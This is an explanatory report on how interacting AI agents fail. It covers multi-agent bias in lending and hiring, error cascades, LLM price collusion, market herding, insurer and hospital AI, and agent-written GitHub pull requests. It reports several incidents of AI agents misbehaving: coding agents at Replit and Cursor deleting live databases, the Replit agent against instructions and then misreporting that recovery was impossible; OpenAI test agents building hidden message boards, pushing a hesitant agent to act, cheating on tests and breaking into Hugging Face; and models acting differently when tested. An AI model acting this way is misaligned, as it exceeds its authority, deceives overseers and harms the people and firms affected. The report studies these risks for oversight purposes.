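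Changes to A2A may come mainly through extensions. Kang and Diponegoro wrote that nobody had proposed a governance extension, but the A2A project had created an experimental *OID4VP In-Task Authorization Extension* (2026) in May, the month before their paper. It covers authorisation during a task, which overlaps with escalation, but not voting or dissent. A2A's *Extension and Protocol Binding Governance* sets out how experimental extensions can become official. Anyone may also publish an extension independently.

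Businesses may adopt such additions slowly. MuleSoft's *A2A Connector Release Notes* (2026) show that its software for linking business systems moved to A2A 1.0.0 in August, five months after that version was finalised, and was still using it in November.

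## Theory and experiments on how interacting agents fail

A system of agents can produce a result that nobody would have approved, even if the protocol delivers every message intact and every agent passes its own checks. In *Compliant with Local Controls, Collectively Discriminatory*, published in September 2026, de la Chica Rodríguez, Vera Díaz and Delgado Romero (2026) of the Spanish bank Santander describe a credit system in which no component breaks its rule, yet one group of applicants gets far fewer loans than an equally creditworthy group.

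### Passing every check and failing overall

In the example, two groups of borrowers are equally creditworthy, but one has short credit histories ("thin files"), so the lender's estimates for its members are less certain. Each component of the system estimates an applicant's creditworthiness, subtracts a penalty for uncertainty, and approves anyone whose score reaches a cut-off:

score = estimate − (caution × uncertainty)

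Suppose caution is 0.3, and uncertainty is 0.30 for long credit histories and 0.65 for thin files. Two applicants with the same estimate of 0.50 then score 0.41 and 0.305. If the cut-off is 0.35, the lender approves the applicant with the long history and rejects the one with the thin file.

The check on each component tests whether applicants with the same final score get the same decision. They always do, so every component passes. The check does not compare approval rates between the groups, so the difference in those rates appears only when somebody adds up each group's decisions.

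The example proves less about groups of agents than the paper's title suggests, because a single component using the formula would also disadvantage people with thin files. It mainly shows that a consistency check does not guarantee an equal outcome.

A simulation in the same paper adds a link between its 200 components, which all grow more cautious in response to a shared signal about losses on the bank's loans. Over 400 steps, the gap in approval rates widened from 5 to 41 percentage points without any violation of the component-level check. In another version, a monitor tracked the gap and reduced the authority of some components whenever it exceeded five points. The gap then stayed at 5.2 points.

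The components are short formulas, not language models, and their settings make caution rise by about 0.012 on average at each update. The simulation was therefore set up to produce a widening gap, and the 41 points are not an estimate for any real bank. The monitor's task was also unrealistically easy, because it could measure the gap directly and act on it without delay.

De la Chica Rodríguez and colleagues propose an architecture called ARIA, which monitors the combined outcomes of agents as well as each agent's own. One of its measures compares the mix of decisions that agents are making with the mix the bank expected:

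M₂ = 1 − D / log 2

D is the Jensen–Shannon divergence, a standard measure of how much two distributions differ. The score is 1 for identical mixes and 0 for mixes with nothing in common. In a second simulation, M₂ raised an alarm a median of 65 steps before prohibited actions reached the violation threshold, compared with 12 steps for a monitor that only counted prohibited actions.

The researchers designed the agents' behaviour to drift in two phases. In the first, which lasted 70 steps, only the mix of permitted actions changed. Of the two monitors, only M₂ could detect this phase, and it would lose that head start if agents went straight to the prohibited action. The paper presents ARIA as a research plan that still needs testing in real institutions.

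### Three fair stages, one unfair chain

A chain can also fail when every stage has a check that measures the right thing. American regulators' four-fifths rule, a rule of thumb for hiring, treats it as a warning sign when a group's selection rate is below 0.8 times the highest group's rate. Suppose an employer buys three agents to screen CVs, hold interviews and mark a test, and each passes group B at 0.9 times the rate of group A. Each agent meets the rule, but group B's selection rate across all three stages is about 0.73 times group A's, which is below the threshold.

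| | Group A | Group B | Ratio at this stage | Ratio so far |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Applicants | 1,000 | 1,000 | | |
| Pass the CV screen | 800 | 720 | 0.9 | 0.9 |
| Pass the interview | 640 | 518 | 0.9 | 0.81 |
| Pass the test | 512 | 373 | 0.9 | 0.729 |

All three vendors can truthfully report a ratio of 0.9, but the employer's whole process has a ratio of 0.729. To keep a three-stage chain at 0.8, each stage would need a ratio of about 0.93. Three stages that each just met the 0.8 threshold would produce an overall ratio of 0.512.

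Multiplying the ratios gives the chain's exact ratio if each one covers only the people who reached that stage. If every vendor tests its agent on the full pool of applicants, the three ratios don't determine the result. The chain's ratio stays at 0.9 if the stages all reject the same people, but falls to 0.4 if each stage rejects different people, because 40% of group A and 16% of group B then get through. The employer can't tell from the vendors' reports which case applies, so it has to measure the whole chain.

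### Testing groups of language models

Real language models also behave differently in groups. In *Emergent Bias and Fairness in Multi-Agent Decision Systems*, Madigan, Kamalaruban and colleagues (2025), most of them at the payments company Visa, tested groups of three models on two standard datasets. The models debated whether a person earned more than $50,000 a year in one, and a borrower's risk of defaulting in the other. They saw each other's answers and reasons for up to five rounds, and nearly always ended up agreeing.

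The researchers built 20 such groups from ten models. One of their measures of bias was the difference in accuracy between men and women. The table shows three groups that answered the income question, each tested with two debate formats.

| Models in the group | Gap for each model alone | Gap for the group, by format |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.1, Gemini 2.5 Pro, Mistral Nemo | 0.109, 0.108, 0.115 | 0.133 and 0.136 |
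| Gemini 2.5 Flash, GPT-4.1 Mini, GPT-4.1 | 0.095, 0.108, 0.109 | 0.092 and 0.077 |
| GPT-4.1, Grok 4, Claude Sonnet 4 | 0.109, 0.158, 0.080 | 0.080 and 0.099 |

GPT-4.1 is in all three groups. One was more biased than any of its members, one was less biased than any of its members, and the third did about as well as its best member or slightly worse. Knowing GPT-4.1's own gap would not have helped predict these results.

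Debate usually reduced the accuracy gap slightly. The median change was a fall of 3% on the income data and 8% on the credit data. But in one comparison in 20, the group's gap was wider than a member's by at least 38% on the income data and at least 45% on the credit data. On another measure of bias, the largest increases were about tenfold.

Some of these changes are small in absolute terms, since a tenfold increase can start from a gap close to zero. The income test covered only 488 people, so a rise from 0.115 to 0.133 could come from the group of agents classifying about five people differently. The models date from 2025 or earlier, so the figures do not measure the bias of current ones. The experiment still supports testing agents together and repeating the test when one of the models changes.

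### Miscoordination, conflict and collusion

In *Multi-Agent Risks from Advanced AI*, Hammond, Chan and colleagues (2025) distinguish three types of failure between agents, according to what the agents are trying to do and whether anyone wants them to cooperate.

Miscoordination occurs when agents with the same goal fail to work together. After a storm, for example, two of the insurer's agents might each book a builder for the same roof, or neither might check the date of the damage because each expects the other to do it.

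Conflict occurs when agents with different goals fail to cooperate. Two insurers' agents might bid against each other for the few available roofers until both insurers pay more than they would have if they had taken turns. Making each agent more obedient would not help, because the insurers' interests differ. A similar contest could develop in healthcare if a hospital's agent added more evidence to each payment request and the payer's agent responded by demanding still more.

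Collusion is cooperation between agents that ought to compete. For instance, agents for rival roofers might all keep their quotes high. Some members of a team can also collude against the team's goal, and *Colosseum* (2026) is about how to audit cooperative systems for this.

A measure that prevents one type of failure can encourage another. The insurer's own agents are less likely to book two builders if they share more information about their plans, but the same sharing among competing roofers' agents may make it easier for them to keep prices high.

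The roof claim, in which agents with a common goal passed on a wrong date, does not fit neatly into any of the three. Hammond and colleagues count the spread of errors among the "network effects" that can lead to failures, along with the tendency of similar agents to fail together.

### Error cascades and shared faults

Small error rates compound quickly over a long chain. If each handoff is correct with probability p, errors are independent, and nobody catches them, a chain of n handoffs is entirely correct with probability pⁿ.

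| Accuracy of each handoff | 3 handoffs | 10 handoffs | 20 handoffs |
|---|---|---|---|
| 99% | 97% | 90% | 82% |
| 95% | 86% | 60% | 36% |
| 90% | 73% | 35% | 12% |

These figures are calculated, not measured, and real chains can do better because later steps catch some errors. If a check after each handoff catches 80% of errors, handoffs that were 95% accurate become 99% accurate, and a chain of ten is entirely correct 90% of the time instead of 60%.

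A check helps much less if the checker tends to make the same mistakes as the agent it checks. Suppose the insurer adds a second agent to verify dates, and each agent misses 5% of wrong dates. If their mistakes are independent, both miss 0.25% of wrong dates. If both run on the same model and fail on the same documents, both miss 5%. Even if only a fifth of each agent's misses come from a shared fault, both miss about 1.2%, more than four times the rate for independent agents.

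Shared faults can also make a system look more reliable than it is. If the agents in a chain of ten are each 95% accurate but always fail together, the chain is right 95% of the time, compared with 60% if they fail independently. An operator would see far fewer failures, but in each one every agent would be wrong at once, including any meant to catch errors.

The same problem can affect many organisations at once. Suppose 20 hospitals each use a scheduling agent that fails on one day in 100. If the failures are independent, three or more agents fail on the same day about once in 1,000 days. If all the agents depend on one faulty model, all 20 fail together on one day in 100. The average number of failures is the same in both cases, but a region can cope far more easily with one hospital going back to paper than with 20.

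This risk is realistic because nearly all the products in the AI Agent Index run on models from three families. Even agents that run on different models may not decide independently if they talk to each other first. Madigan and colleagues cite an earlier experiment in which groups of agents developed a preference for one option although individual agents had shown none. In another, agents in a discussion settled on a biased answer even when instructed to argue for the opposite. An agent may therefore check another's work better if it hasn't first seen the other agent's conclusion.

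### Collusion without communication

Sellers can keep prices high without communicating with each other. Suppose two roofers' agents each earn $10,000 a month while both quote high prices. If one undercuts the other, it earns $15,000 that month, but the other then cuts its prices too, and both earn $5,000 a month from then on. Undercutting therefore gains the first agent $5,000 once and loses it $5,000 in every later month. If the agent expects this response, and future profits matter to its principal, it earns the most by keeping its prices high.

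In *Algorithmic Collusion by Large Language Models*, Fish, Gonczarowski and Shorrer (2024) had language models set prices for competing sellers in a simulated market. The agents quickly reached prices and profits above the competitive level without being told to collude. Small, seemingly innocent changes in the wording of their instructions affected how high prices went. The researchers traced part of the effect to the agents' concern about starting a price war.

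In *AI-Powered Trading, Algorithmic Collusion, and Price Efficiency*, Dou, Goldstein and Ji found something similar in a simulated financial market. Their traders were reinforcement-learning programs, which learn profitable actions by trial and error, rather than language models. Without agreeing or communicating, the programs learned to trade less aggressively than competition would normally force them to, which kept their profits high.

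Two mechanisms produced this result. In some conditions, the programs learned to punish aggressive trading, much as in the price war between roofers. In others, every program wrongly learned to avoid aggressive trades because some had lost money by bad luck. This second mechanism is a fault the programs share, and it doesn't require any of them to predict what its rivals will do.

A regulator cannot assume that agents built on language models will collude just as Dou, Goldstein and Ji's programs did. In simulations by the European Central Bank (ECB), such agents coordinated less than reinforcement-learning systems but were harder to predict, according to dig.watch's *European Central Bank examines systemic risks linked to AI-driven finance*.

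To detect collusion of this kind, a supervisor would have to look at prices and trades, but high prices might only reflect high costs. To tell the difference, the supervisor would need to estimate the competitive price, which researchers know in a simulation because they set the costs and demand.

### Microsoft's simulated marketplace

Agents can also fail the people they represent even when nobody in the market colludes. Microsoft researchers built *Magentic Marketplace* (2025), a simulated economy in which some agents act for customers and others for competing businesses. A customer's agent searches for suitable businesses, messages them, compares their offers and makes a purchase. The researchers measured how well the customers did.

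The strongest models came close to the best possible result when the search returned the right businesses. They did worse under more realistic conditions with more options. The models also strongly tended to accept the first offer they received, which rewarded businesses more for replying quickly than for offering a good deal.

If the insurer's agent did this when it asked builders for quotes, the builder that replied fastest would tend to win the job. Builders would then have a reason to invest in faster agents instead of better or cheaper repairs. Each purchase might look acceptable in the insurer's records, since the winning quote could be within budget and meet the specification. The insurer would notice the pattern only by comparing the quotes its agent accepted with those it turned down.

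The models used in the pricing and marketplace experiments are now outdated. Newer models may be better at comparing offers, but greater skill does not necessarily reduce collusion. A model that plans further ahead could be more likely to foresee a price war and avoid it by keeping prices high, or it might recognise the situation as collusion and refuse to take part. Small changes in the instructions affected prices in Fish, Gonczarowski and Shorrer's experiment, so a company needs to test the model it uses with the instructions it will actually give.

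### From simulations to live markets and hospitals

Simulations allow tests that would be dangerous or impossible in real life. A hospital could put a false drug allergy into a simulated patient's record and count how many agents act on it before one raises an alarm. It could then repeat the test with a different model or an extra check and compare the results.

The hospital could learn from the result how an error can spread and which design limits it better, but not how often such errors occur or how many patients they would harm. Both depend on people the simulation leaves out, such as a nurse who knows the patient or a pharmacist who questions an unusual order. Utah's trial of prescription renewals offers better evidence on the real error rate because physicians reviewed requests from patients, but it tested one company's system rather than a chain of agents from several organisations.

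Simulated markets have similar gaps. Real exchanges can halt trading, banks limit how much their traders can lose, and human traders may step in when prices look wrong. Any of these could stop a spiral that would continue in a simulation. But a simple model may also omit pressures found in real markets, such as borrowed money and customers who all want their savings back at once, so it can understate the danger.

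In the June speech *Agents of change*, Breeden (2026) noted evidence that some models behave differently in testing than in real use. An agent that competes honestly when it is obviously being tested might not do so when it manages real money.

Researchers can sometimes run real-world experiments instead of simulations. The trial of AI interviews in the Philippines randomly assigned applicants and measured who got jobs. This approach works when the effects fall mainly on individual people. But researchers can't randomly assign financial systems to crash, so they rely more on simulation to study market crashes.

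### Correlated agents in financial markets

Markets can become unstable when many traders do the same thing at once, even if each has a good reason. Gong (2026), in *AI Agents in Financial Markets*, sets out a model of how AI agents might affect this risk. It describes each agent by five properties:

- **Autonomy**: how far it can act without human approval.
- **Heterogeneity**: how much its model, data and goals differ from those of other agents.
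- **Coupling**: how far it reacts to the same signals as others, and at the same speed.
- **Concentration**: how much it depends on the same suppliers as others.
- **Observability**: how well supervisors can reconstruct its decisions and intervene.

Agents read prices and news, decide, and then act, subject to any limits and approvals. Their combined trades move prices, which they all read in the next round. Gong separates an agent's decision from the action that follows because two banks may get the same advice from their agents at the same moment but act on it differently. If one bank requires a manager's approval, its trade reaches the market later or not at all.

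The model measures how alike the agents' actions are by the average correlation between pairs of traders. This correlation rises with coupling and concentration and falls with heterogeneity. A standard formula for adding correlated quantities shows why even a small correlation matters. For 100 traders of equal size, the typical swing in their combined orders can be measured in multiples of one trader's typical swing.

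| Average correlation between traders | Typical swing in combined orders |
|---|---|
| 0 | 10 |
| 0.1 | 33 |
| 0.5 | 71 |
| 1 | 100 |

When trades are uncorrelated, most of the buying and selling cancels out. A correlation of 0.1 more than triples the net swing, even though no trader has become larger or takes more risk, so a bank that examined only its own agent would see no change.

Gong draws three propositions from the model. Diverse agents are more likely to help prices reflect information. Strong coupling makes herding, sudden losses of liquidity (the ability to trade without moving the price much) and sharp price swings more likely. Risk to the whole system rises disproportionately when autonomy and concentration grow faster than supervisors' ability to see and control what agents do.

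All three are plausible, but they are reasoned conjectures. Gong has not calibrated the model to data or fully solved it, and the model does not specify how strongly each property affects the market. It therefore cannot be used to determine how much concentration is too much. The paper's empirical part measures how share prices moved after companies announced new AI agents, which is evidence about investors' expectations, not about how agents trade.

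### The Bank of England's tests and its November assessment

Central banks are trying to learn more through simulation. Breeden (2026) said in *Response to TSC inquiry report on AI in financial services*, a letter to Parliament's Treasury Committee on 1 April, that the Bank of England was working on ways to find out when trading agents might herd and make a crisis worse. Herding, in the strict sense, means setting aside one's own information to follow others. Agents can also make the same trade because they run on the same model and read the same news, and the two problems may need different remedies.

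*Project Logos* is a collaboration between the Bank for International Settlements (BIS, an organisation owned by central banks), the Bank of England and Germany's Bundesbank. It puts portfolio managers based on language models into a simulated market and compares them with managers that follow fixed rules. Researchers can vary the conditions to find out what makes the agents' decisions more or less alike. The comparison is useful because rule-based programs can also make correlated trades, so such trades among language models would not by themselves show that the models had added a new risk.

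The project was still under way in June 2026 and had not reported results. BIS's outline also includes tests of behaviour under stress and of ways to change that behaviour. Breeden suggested two possible safeguards that such work could explore: giving agents goals that take the public interest into account, and market-wide "kill switches" that would limit or stop trading if faulty models caused a collapse.

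The danger still lies mostly in the future. In June, Breeden said that trading firms mainly used autonomous AI for lower-risk tasks such as research, but that this could change quickly. The April letter had also reported no use of agentic AI on a scale that would threaten the financial system.

By November the tone was more worried. The Bank of England's *Financial Stability Report* (2026), published on 26 November, said that recent incidents had shown how hard it is to control individual agents and the dynamics between them. It linked advances in AI to greater cyber and operational risks, and to closer connections between financial firms that rely on the same technology and suppliers. The ECB's *Financial Stability Review* (2026), also published in November, warned of heavy reliance on a few outside providers.

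Business Quarter reported that the Bank's Financial Policy Committee still considered the use of agents in systemically important functions limited. The committee was concerned, among other things, that agents could speed up movements of deposits and investments, leaving banks and regulators less time to respond. If millions of customers' agents moved savings to safer or better-paying accounts within minutes of the same news, a bank could run short of cash even though every agent had done its job correctly.

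Jonathan Hall, a member of the committee, had warned earlier in November that trading agents could also collude and threaten the supply of liquidity, according to *Bank of England warns AI trading agents could amplify market stress* (Jakubowski, 2026). The committee wants safeguards to develop as firms give agents more authority. It also said it is unresolved who is liable, and who compensates the customer, when an agent's transaction goes wrong.

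## Observed interactions and incidents outside the laboratory

In mid-2026, companies still rarely connected agents to one another on purpose. Reid and colleagues consulted people from online marketplaces, insurers, financial firms and start-ups that supply agents. The people consulted had not yet seen an organisation link agents from several business functions through an explicit protocol. Reid and colleagues thank ten people for these consultations, so the finding is the informed opinion of a small group and doesn't measure how often companies link agents.

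Most of the companies' agents either did internal work that a person or a test could check, or dealt with customers under tight limits. Some customer-facing systems had several stages, in which a router agent might read a query and hand it to a specialist agent, but often only one agent was active at a time. The router also passed on the whole original query, which left little room for distortion. The claims agents in the roof example lack this protection, because the assessment agent works from the triage agent's record and never sees the invoice.

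The exceptions were worker agents in coding tools, colleagues' assistants that shared documents, and consumers' agents that used companies' online services. Consumers can start using an agent without asking a risk or compliance department, so companies' interactions with consumers' agents may grow faster than the interactions they plan. A firm's list of the agents it owns would not include consumers' agents.

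### Agents meeting in shared code

Software development offers the best count of how often agents meet. GitHub, a website where programmers store and develop code, keeps public records of proposed changes, called pull requests. *AI Agent Pull Requests on GitHub* (Xu, Subramanian and Karthik, 2026) examined 33,596 pull requests that agents had written in 2,807 projects. About 79% were open at the same time as another agent-written one in the same project. In all but 0.5% of these overlapping pairs, both pull requests came from the same product, such as OpenAI's Codex.

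The researchers then took one overlapping pair from each of 747 projects and tried to combine the two changes. Of the 716 pairs they could test, 20% conflicted when both changes came from the same product and 42% when they came from different products. The two groups came from different projects, so the gap may partly reflect how those projects work. In about 27% of the conflicts, one agent had edited a file that the other had deleted.

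Version-control software flags conflicts of this kind before anyone accepts the changes. It can miss conflicts in how the code works, for instance when one agent changes the inputs a function needs and another adds code that calls it the old way.

The agents overlapped much more than they communicated. *Humans Integrate, Agents Fix* (2026) found that people referred to agent-written pull requests 1,922 times, and agents only 88 times. A rule covering only messages between agents would therefore have missed most of the contact in these projects.

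Agents also review each other's code. Selvanayagam and Ghaleb (2026), in *AI-to-AI Code Reviews of GitHub Pull Requests*, identified 2.83 million agent-written pull requests. AI products reviewed 8.8% of them, and 1.6% were reviewed by a different product from the one that wrote the code. The number reviewed by a different product rose from 57 in the first quarter of 2025 to 25,492 in the third. Many coding agents appeared only in early 2025, so some growth was inevitable. The counts are minimums because they include only AI products that left an identifiable signature.

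In about five out of six of the AI-reviewed cases, the same product both wrote and reviewed the code, so the reviewer may share the author's faults. In a sample of popular projects, *These Aren't the Reviews You're Looking For* (2026) found that 61% of agent-written pull requests had no recorded review and another 23% had reviews only from agents. A person may still have read the code before accepting it, since reading without commenting leaves no record.

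### How closely people watch their agents

Companies that sell models can observe how customers use them, which avoids some of the problems of asking managers. Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026) covers 998,481 tool calls (single actions, such as running a program or sending a message) by customers' agents, and sessions in Claude Code, the company's own coding agent.

Software engineering accounted for nearly 50% of the tool calls. Business intelligence, customer service, sales, finance and e-commerce each accounted for a few percent at most. Counting tool calls exaggerates the share of coding, because a coding agent may edit files hundreds of times to finish one job, while an agent that approves a loan might need only a few calls.

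About 73% of the calls appeared to have some human involvement, and about 8,000 calls in the sample (0.8%) appeared to take an irreversible action, such as sending an email to a customer. On the simplest tasks, 87% of calls had some human involvement, compared with 67% on complex ones.

The study used Claude to rate calls from 1 to 10 for autonomy and risk. Calls that retrieved patients' medical records averaged 3.2 for autonomy and 4.4 for risk, while calls that traded cryptocurrency for profit averaged 7.7 and 2.2. Anthropic could not tell whether the trades were real or part of a test.

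In data from Claude Code, new users let the agent run without approving any individual action in about 20% of sessions, while people who had used it for 750 sessions did so in over 40%. Experienced users also interrupted the agent more often, in around 9% of turns (stretches of work between the user's messages), compared with 5% for people with about ten sessions.

Anthropic interprets this as a move from approving each step to watching and stepping in when needed. On the five-level scale, that is a move from L4 towards L5. Another possible explanation is that people who dislike leaving an agent alone stop using the product before they reach 750 sessions. The interruption rate also does not measure whether anyone was watching during the other 91% of turns.

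A later study by Anthropic covers about 400,000 Claude Code sessions from October 2025 to April 2026. It reports that the share of GitHub projects with coding-agent activity had more than doubled since late 2025, and that users spent an average of 20 hours a week with Claude Code. These figures measure growth in the use of agents for coding, so they provide little evidence about their use in banks or hospitals.

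The tool-call data cannot show how often agents interact, because the researchers analysed each call separately and could not link calls into a sequence. For example, if an insurer's assessment agent passed a claim to its payment agent, the sample might contain a call from each without any sign that one had led to the other.

### Insurers' AI and hospitals' AI

*Toward Responsible AI in Health Insurance Decision-Making* (Mello, Trotsyuk and colleagues, 2026) describes rapid adoption of AI by American hospitals and health insurers. Hospitals bought tools to write documents and insurers bought tools to read them, so the tools now process each other's output, although neither side set out to build a joint system.

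| Step | Whose AI | What it can do |
|---|---|---|
| Visit | Hospital's | Draft notes from the consultation |
| Coding | Hospital's | Turn the notes into billing codes |
| Request | Hospital's | Find evidence in the patient's record to support the treatment |
| Review | Insurer's | Compare the request or claim with the coverage rules |
| Appeal | Hospital's or patient's | Draft a letter that contests a refusal |

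An error can pass down this chain, as the wrong date did in the roof claim. If the first tool leaves a failed treatment out of the notes, the insurer's tool may wrongly find that the patient skipped the cheaper option. Céline Gounder's *The “AI vs AI” Era of Medical Claims, and What It Means* points out that many refusals concern how the care was documented rather than whether the patient needed it.

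Doctors' and insurers' software can also adapt to each other. Bruce Scott, a former president of the American Medical Association, told ENTtoday in *The Battle of the Bots Comes to Prior Authorization* that "their bot is going to talk to my bot". He expects doctors' software to learn what wording gets a request approved, and insurers' software to learn to refuse it. Patients are also using AI to fight refusals, according to InsuranceNewsNet's *AI vs. AI*.

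The volume of requests gives both sides a reason to automate. Medicare Advantage plans, private alternatives to standard Medicare, received close to 53 million prior authorisation requests in 2024, according to Insurance Thought Leadership's *AI's New Role in Prior Authorizations*. Stanford Law School's *When AI Algorithms Decide Whether Your Insurance Will Cover Your Care* reports that these plans approved more than 93% of requests from 2019 to 2023. At the 2024 volume, a refusal rate of 7% would mean about 3.7 million refusals a year.

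More than 80% of appealed refusals end in approval, so cheaper appeals could help many patients. Insurers would also receive many more letters, and so have another reason to let software read them. The success rate might fall as people began to appeal weaker cases.

AI on both sides could also reduce disputes. Insurers cannot see the full medical record and rely on summaries that non-clinical staff often prepare. Stanford Law School argues that AI could help those staff find the right clinical details, which would prevent refusals caused by incomplete forms. But a representative of the National Rural Health Association told Healthcare Brew (2025) that rural hospitals have fewer staff to answer refusals, so a faster exchange could leave them further behind.

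The 53 million is a count of requests, and nobody has published how many involved AI on both the sending and the reviewing side. In many cases a clerk still sends the request and a clinician signs the refusal. Many of the tools involved are not agents, because they only draft or classify text.

### Applicants' AI and employers' AI

A similar exchange has developed in hiring. An employer uses AI to write a job advertisement, and an applicant pastes it into a chatbot, which rewrites their CV to match. The employer's screening software then scores the CV partly on how well it matches the advertisement. If the applicant also uses a browser agent to fill in and submit the form, an agent may have handled the application from start to finish.

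Applicants' use of AI encourages recruiters to use it, and vice versa. When an application takes two minutes instead of an hour, people send more of them. Recruiters cannot read them all, so they rely more on screening software, which gives applicants more reason to write for the software. The New York Times reported in June 2025 that LinkedIn was receiving about 11,000 applications a minute, over 45% more than a year earlier, and linked the surge to AI tools. The number of job seekers also affects that figure, so AI may explain only part of the rise.

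The screening software may also favour text from its own model. In *AI Self-preferencing in Algorithmic Hiring* (2025), Jiannan Xu, Gujie Li and Jane Yi Jiang simulated hiring in 24 occupations. Candidates who used the screening model to write their CVs were 23% to 60% more likely to be shortlisted than equally qualified candidates who wrote their own. An employer would miss this bias if it tested the screening tool only on CVs written by people.

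Real employers' results may differ from simulated ones, and the SHRM figures suggest that only a small minority of organisations screened CVs with AI in 2025.

### Deleted databases and a cloud outage

The best-documented failures of AI agents come from software companies, whose services banks, hospitals and employers rely on. *The Agent Incident Registry* (Kumar, HN and colleagues, 2026) reports that in July 2025 a coding agent from Replit deleted a live database during a freeze on changes, despite repeated instructions to leave it alone. The agent had permission to change live data, and no other agent was reported to be involved.

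The user, software investor Jason Lemkin, noticed the loss and described it publicly. By Lemkin's account, the agent wrongly said it could not restore the data, but an ordinary rollback worked. Replit then began to keep test databases separate from live ones. The agent had ignored clear instructions, so better ones might not have helped, but removing its write access to live data would have prevented the deletion.

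*An AI Agent Wiped a Company Database — Then Apologized* (Mallett, 2026) reports that in April 2026 a coding agent in the programming tool Cursor wiped another company's database in nine seconds. That is too little time for a person to read an alert, understand it and stop the agent. A safeguard would have had to act beforehand, by withholding permission to delete the database or requiring a person's approval.

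Interacting programs caused a much larger failure in October 2025, although none of them was an AI agent. Amazon's cloud service runs several copies of a program that updates the internet addresses that other software uses to find one of its databases. By Amazon's account, one copy fell behind and replaced a newer list of addresses with an old one. A second copy, which was clearing away outdated lists, then deleted it and left the database with no address.

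The first copy had checked that its list was the newest, but the check was out of date by the time it wrote the list. The second copy correctly identified the list as old. Engineers traced the fault, restored the addresses by hand and switched the automation off. The database was reachable again within about three hours, but knock-on faults lasted most of the day and disrupted many services, including those of several British banks. One company controlled every program involved and could read all the logs. If the two copies had belonged to different companies, each company's engineers would have needed the other's records to find the cause.

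### OpenAI's agents and Hugging Face

In July 2026, agents that OpenAI was testing broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models and data. This is the largest documented case of agents cooperating without permission. OpenAI was running tens of thousands of the agents separately, with reduced safeguards, on a very hard cybersecurity test. They could run code on isolated virtual computers but had no authorised way to contact one another or use the internet.

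OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) dates the first contact to 12 May, when an agent in a training run left a note on an internal software server asking others for a missing file. Other agents found and answered such notes, and the server became a message board. An internal team saw some of this activity in late May.

On 4 July, heavy use by agents made the server fail. Security staff closed some of the weaknesses and rebuilt the server, which also erased the messages. The people leading the response did not know about the message board, so they treated the outage as a security problem and restarted the tests. By 8 July, the agents had set up a new board.

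Axios' *The 5 craziest discoveries from OpenAI's HuggingFace investigation* (2026) reports that about 1,200 agents found the board and exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files, and that roughly 700 joined the attack on Hugging Face. Many were looking for answers to the test. About 93% of the tasks they discussed were among the 22% that no OpenAI model had ever solved.

The messages also changed what agents did. One agent paused because an action seemed to fall outside its task, and another then posted "GO" with a six-minute deadline. OpenAI cites this as an example of agents not consistently distrusting goals from other agents. It is a clear case of the authorisation problem, because no person had given either agent the authority to approve the action.

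Hugging Face disclosed the intrusion on 16 July. Three days later, OpenAI's security monitoring flagged unusual use of login credentials, and staff began to stop the tests. They connected the activity to Hugging Face on 20 July. OpenAI quarantined the model mainly responsible, delayed its largest training runs and reported no effect on customers' data. The research groups METR and Redwood Research investigated separately.

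OpenAI had weakened the safeguards and set the agents to look for security flaws, so the case is not typical of business use. It is still strong evidence that owning every agent does not guarantee control of their interactions. OpenAI had the authority to read every log and shut down every test, but the people responding to the first outage did not know the agents were communicating.

### Why incident counts are not failure rates

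Catalogues of incidents can show that a type of failure happens, but not how often. Kumar and colleagues collected 487 public records of events involving AI agents and similar systems. In 285 of these, researchers had reported a weakness or demonstrated an attack, and only five of those led to harm. Another 92 records describe failures with no attacker, and 87 of those caused harm. The proportion of harmful cases therefore depends heavily on how many researchers' reports the catalogue includes.

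The catalogue also doesn't count the agents that worked properly. Ten deleted databases would be much more alarming among a thousand agents than among a billion, but the ten records would look the same. Kumar and colleagues therefore warn against reading a trend into their figures. Where a generative system acted, 54% of cases with fully autonomous systems involved harm, compared with 8% of cases with assistants, but the two groups of cases entered the catalogue in different ways.

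Most failures probably never become public. In the survey for Cequence, about 131 of 202 organisations reported an out-of-scope action or a near-miss. That number equals more than a quarter of the catalogue's total, though it comes from a small sample of companies. Banks and hospitals may have legal and commercial reasons not to disclose failures, so the shortage of named cases in finance, healthcare and hiring is weak evidence that agents there are safer.

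Failures between agents are especially hard to count. Bouke (2026), in *A Competing-Hazards Systematization of Loss of Control in Autonomous Agents*, reviewed 22 incident reports and found that seven involved several agents. In all seven, the agents used a shared channel in a way nobody had intended. Only one of the 22 reports came from ordinary deployment, and the rest came from tests and training, where developers look closely and sometimes publish what they find.

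The way researchers select cases can also hide interactions. *When AI Agents Act on Our Behalf* (2026) drew 695 incidents from 3,754 records in two public databases, but it looked for failures between agents and people. A failure that began between two agents would appear there only through its effect on a person. The insurer in the roof example might record "incorrect payment" and never learn that the mistake had passed through three agents. OpenAI's outage on 4 July would have been treated as an ordinary server failure if nobody had re-examined it after the intrusion.

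### The 2010 Flash Crash

Regulators have traced in detail at least one failure involving interactions between automated systems. On the afternoon of 6 May 2010, American share prices fell sharply and mostly recovered within about half an hour. The Dow Jones index fell by almost 1,000 points, or about 9%, at its lowest. The programs involved followed trading rules and were not AI agents, but they reacted to one another through the market much as agents might.

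The Securities and Exchange Commission and the Commodity Futures Trading Commission published their findings that September. In an already nervous market, an investment firm had started a program to sell 75,000 futures contracts on the S&P 500 share index, worth about $4.1 billion. The program aimed to sell at 9% of the previous minute's trading volume, regardless of price or time.

High-frequency trading firms, whose programs buy and sell within fractions of a second, bought many of the contracts and soon began to sell them on. Because there were few other buyers, the firms traded the same contracts back and forth. In one 14-second period they traded more than 27,000 contracts but added only about 200 to their combined holdings. The selling program sold faster in response to this extra volume, because it was designed on the assumption that higher volume meant the market could absorb more.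 It worked as its owner had specified, so a test of the program by itself would have found no fault.

An automatic safeguard at the futures exchange stopped trading for five seconds. Buyers returned during the pause, and the price of the futures began to recover. Many shares kept falling because other firms' programs had paused or withdrawn. Over 20,000 trades went through at prices more than 60% away from those shortly before, some as low as a cent. The exchanges later cancelled these trades.

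Regulators first introduced trading pauses for any share whose price moved too far in five minutes. They later replaced these with moving price limits, which block trades outside a set range. They also banned the placeholder offers that had produced the one-cent trades, and required brokers to check orders automatically before sending them to an exchange. The price limits work even if nobody knows which program is at fault, so they suit a market where no single firm can see or control all the others.

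Although exchanges had recorded the trades, investigators took almost five months to publish the official report on the cause of the crash, partly because they had to combine data from many sources. The regulators then ordered a single audit trail covering orders across American stock markets. In 2015, prosecutors charged a British trader, Navinder Sarao, with placing large orders that he meant to cancel, and argued that this had contributed to the crash. He pleaded guilty the next year. The 2010 report had not mentioned those orders as a cause, and economists still disagree about how much they contributed.

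## What laws and official guidance require

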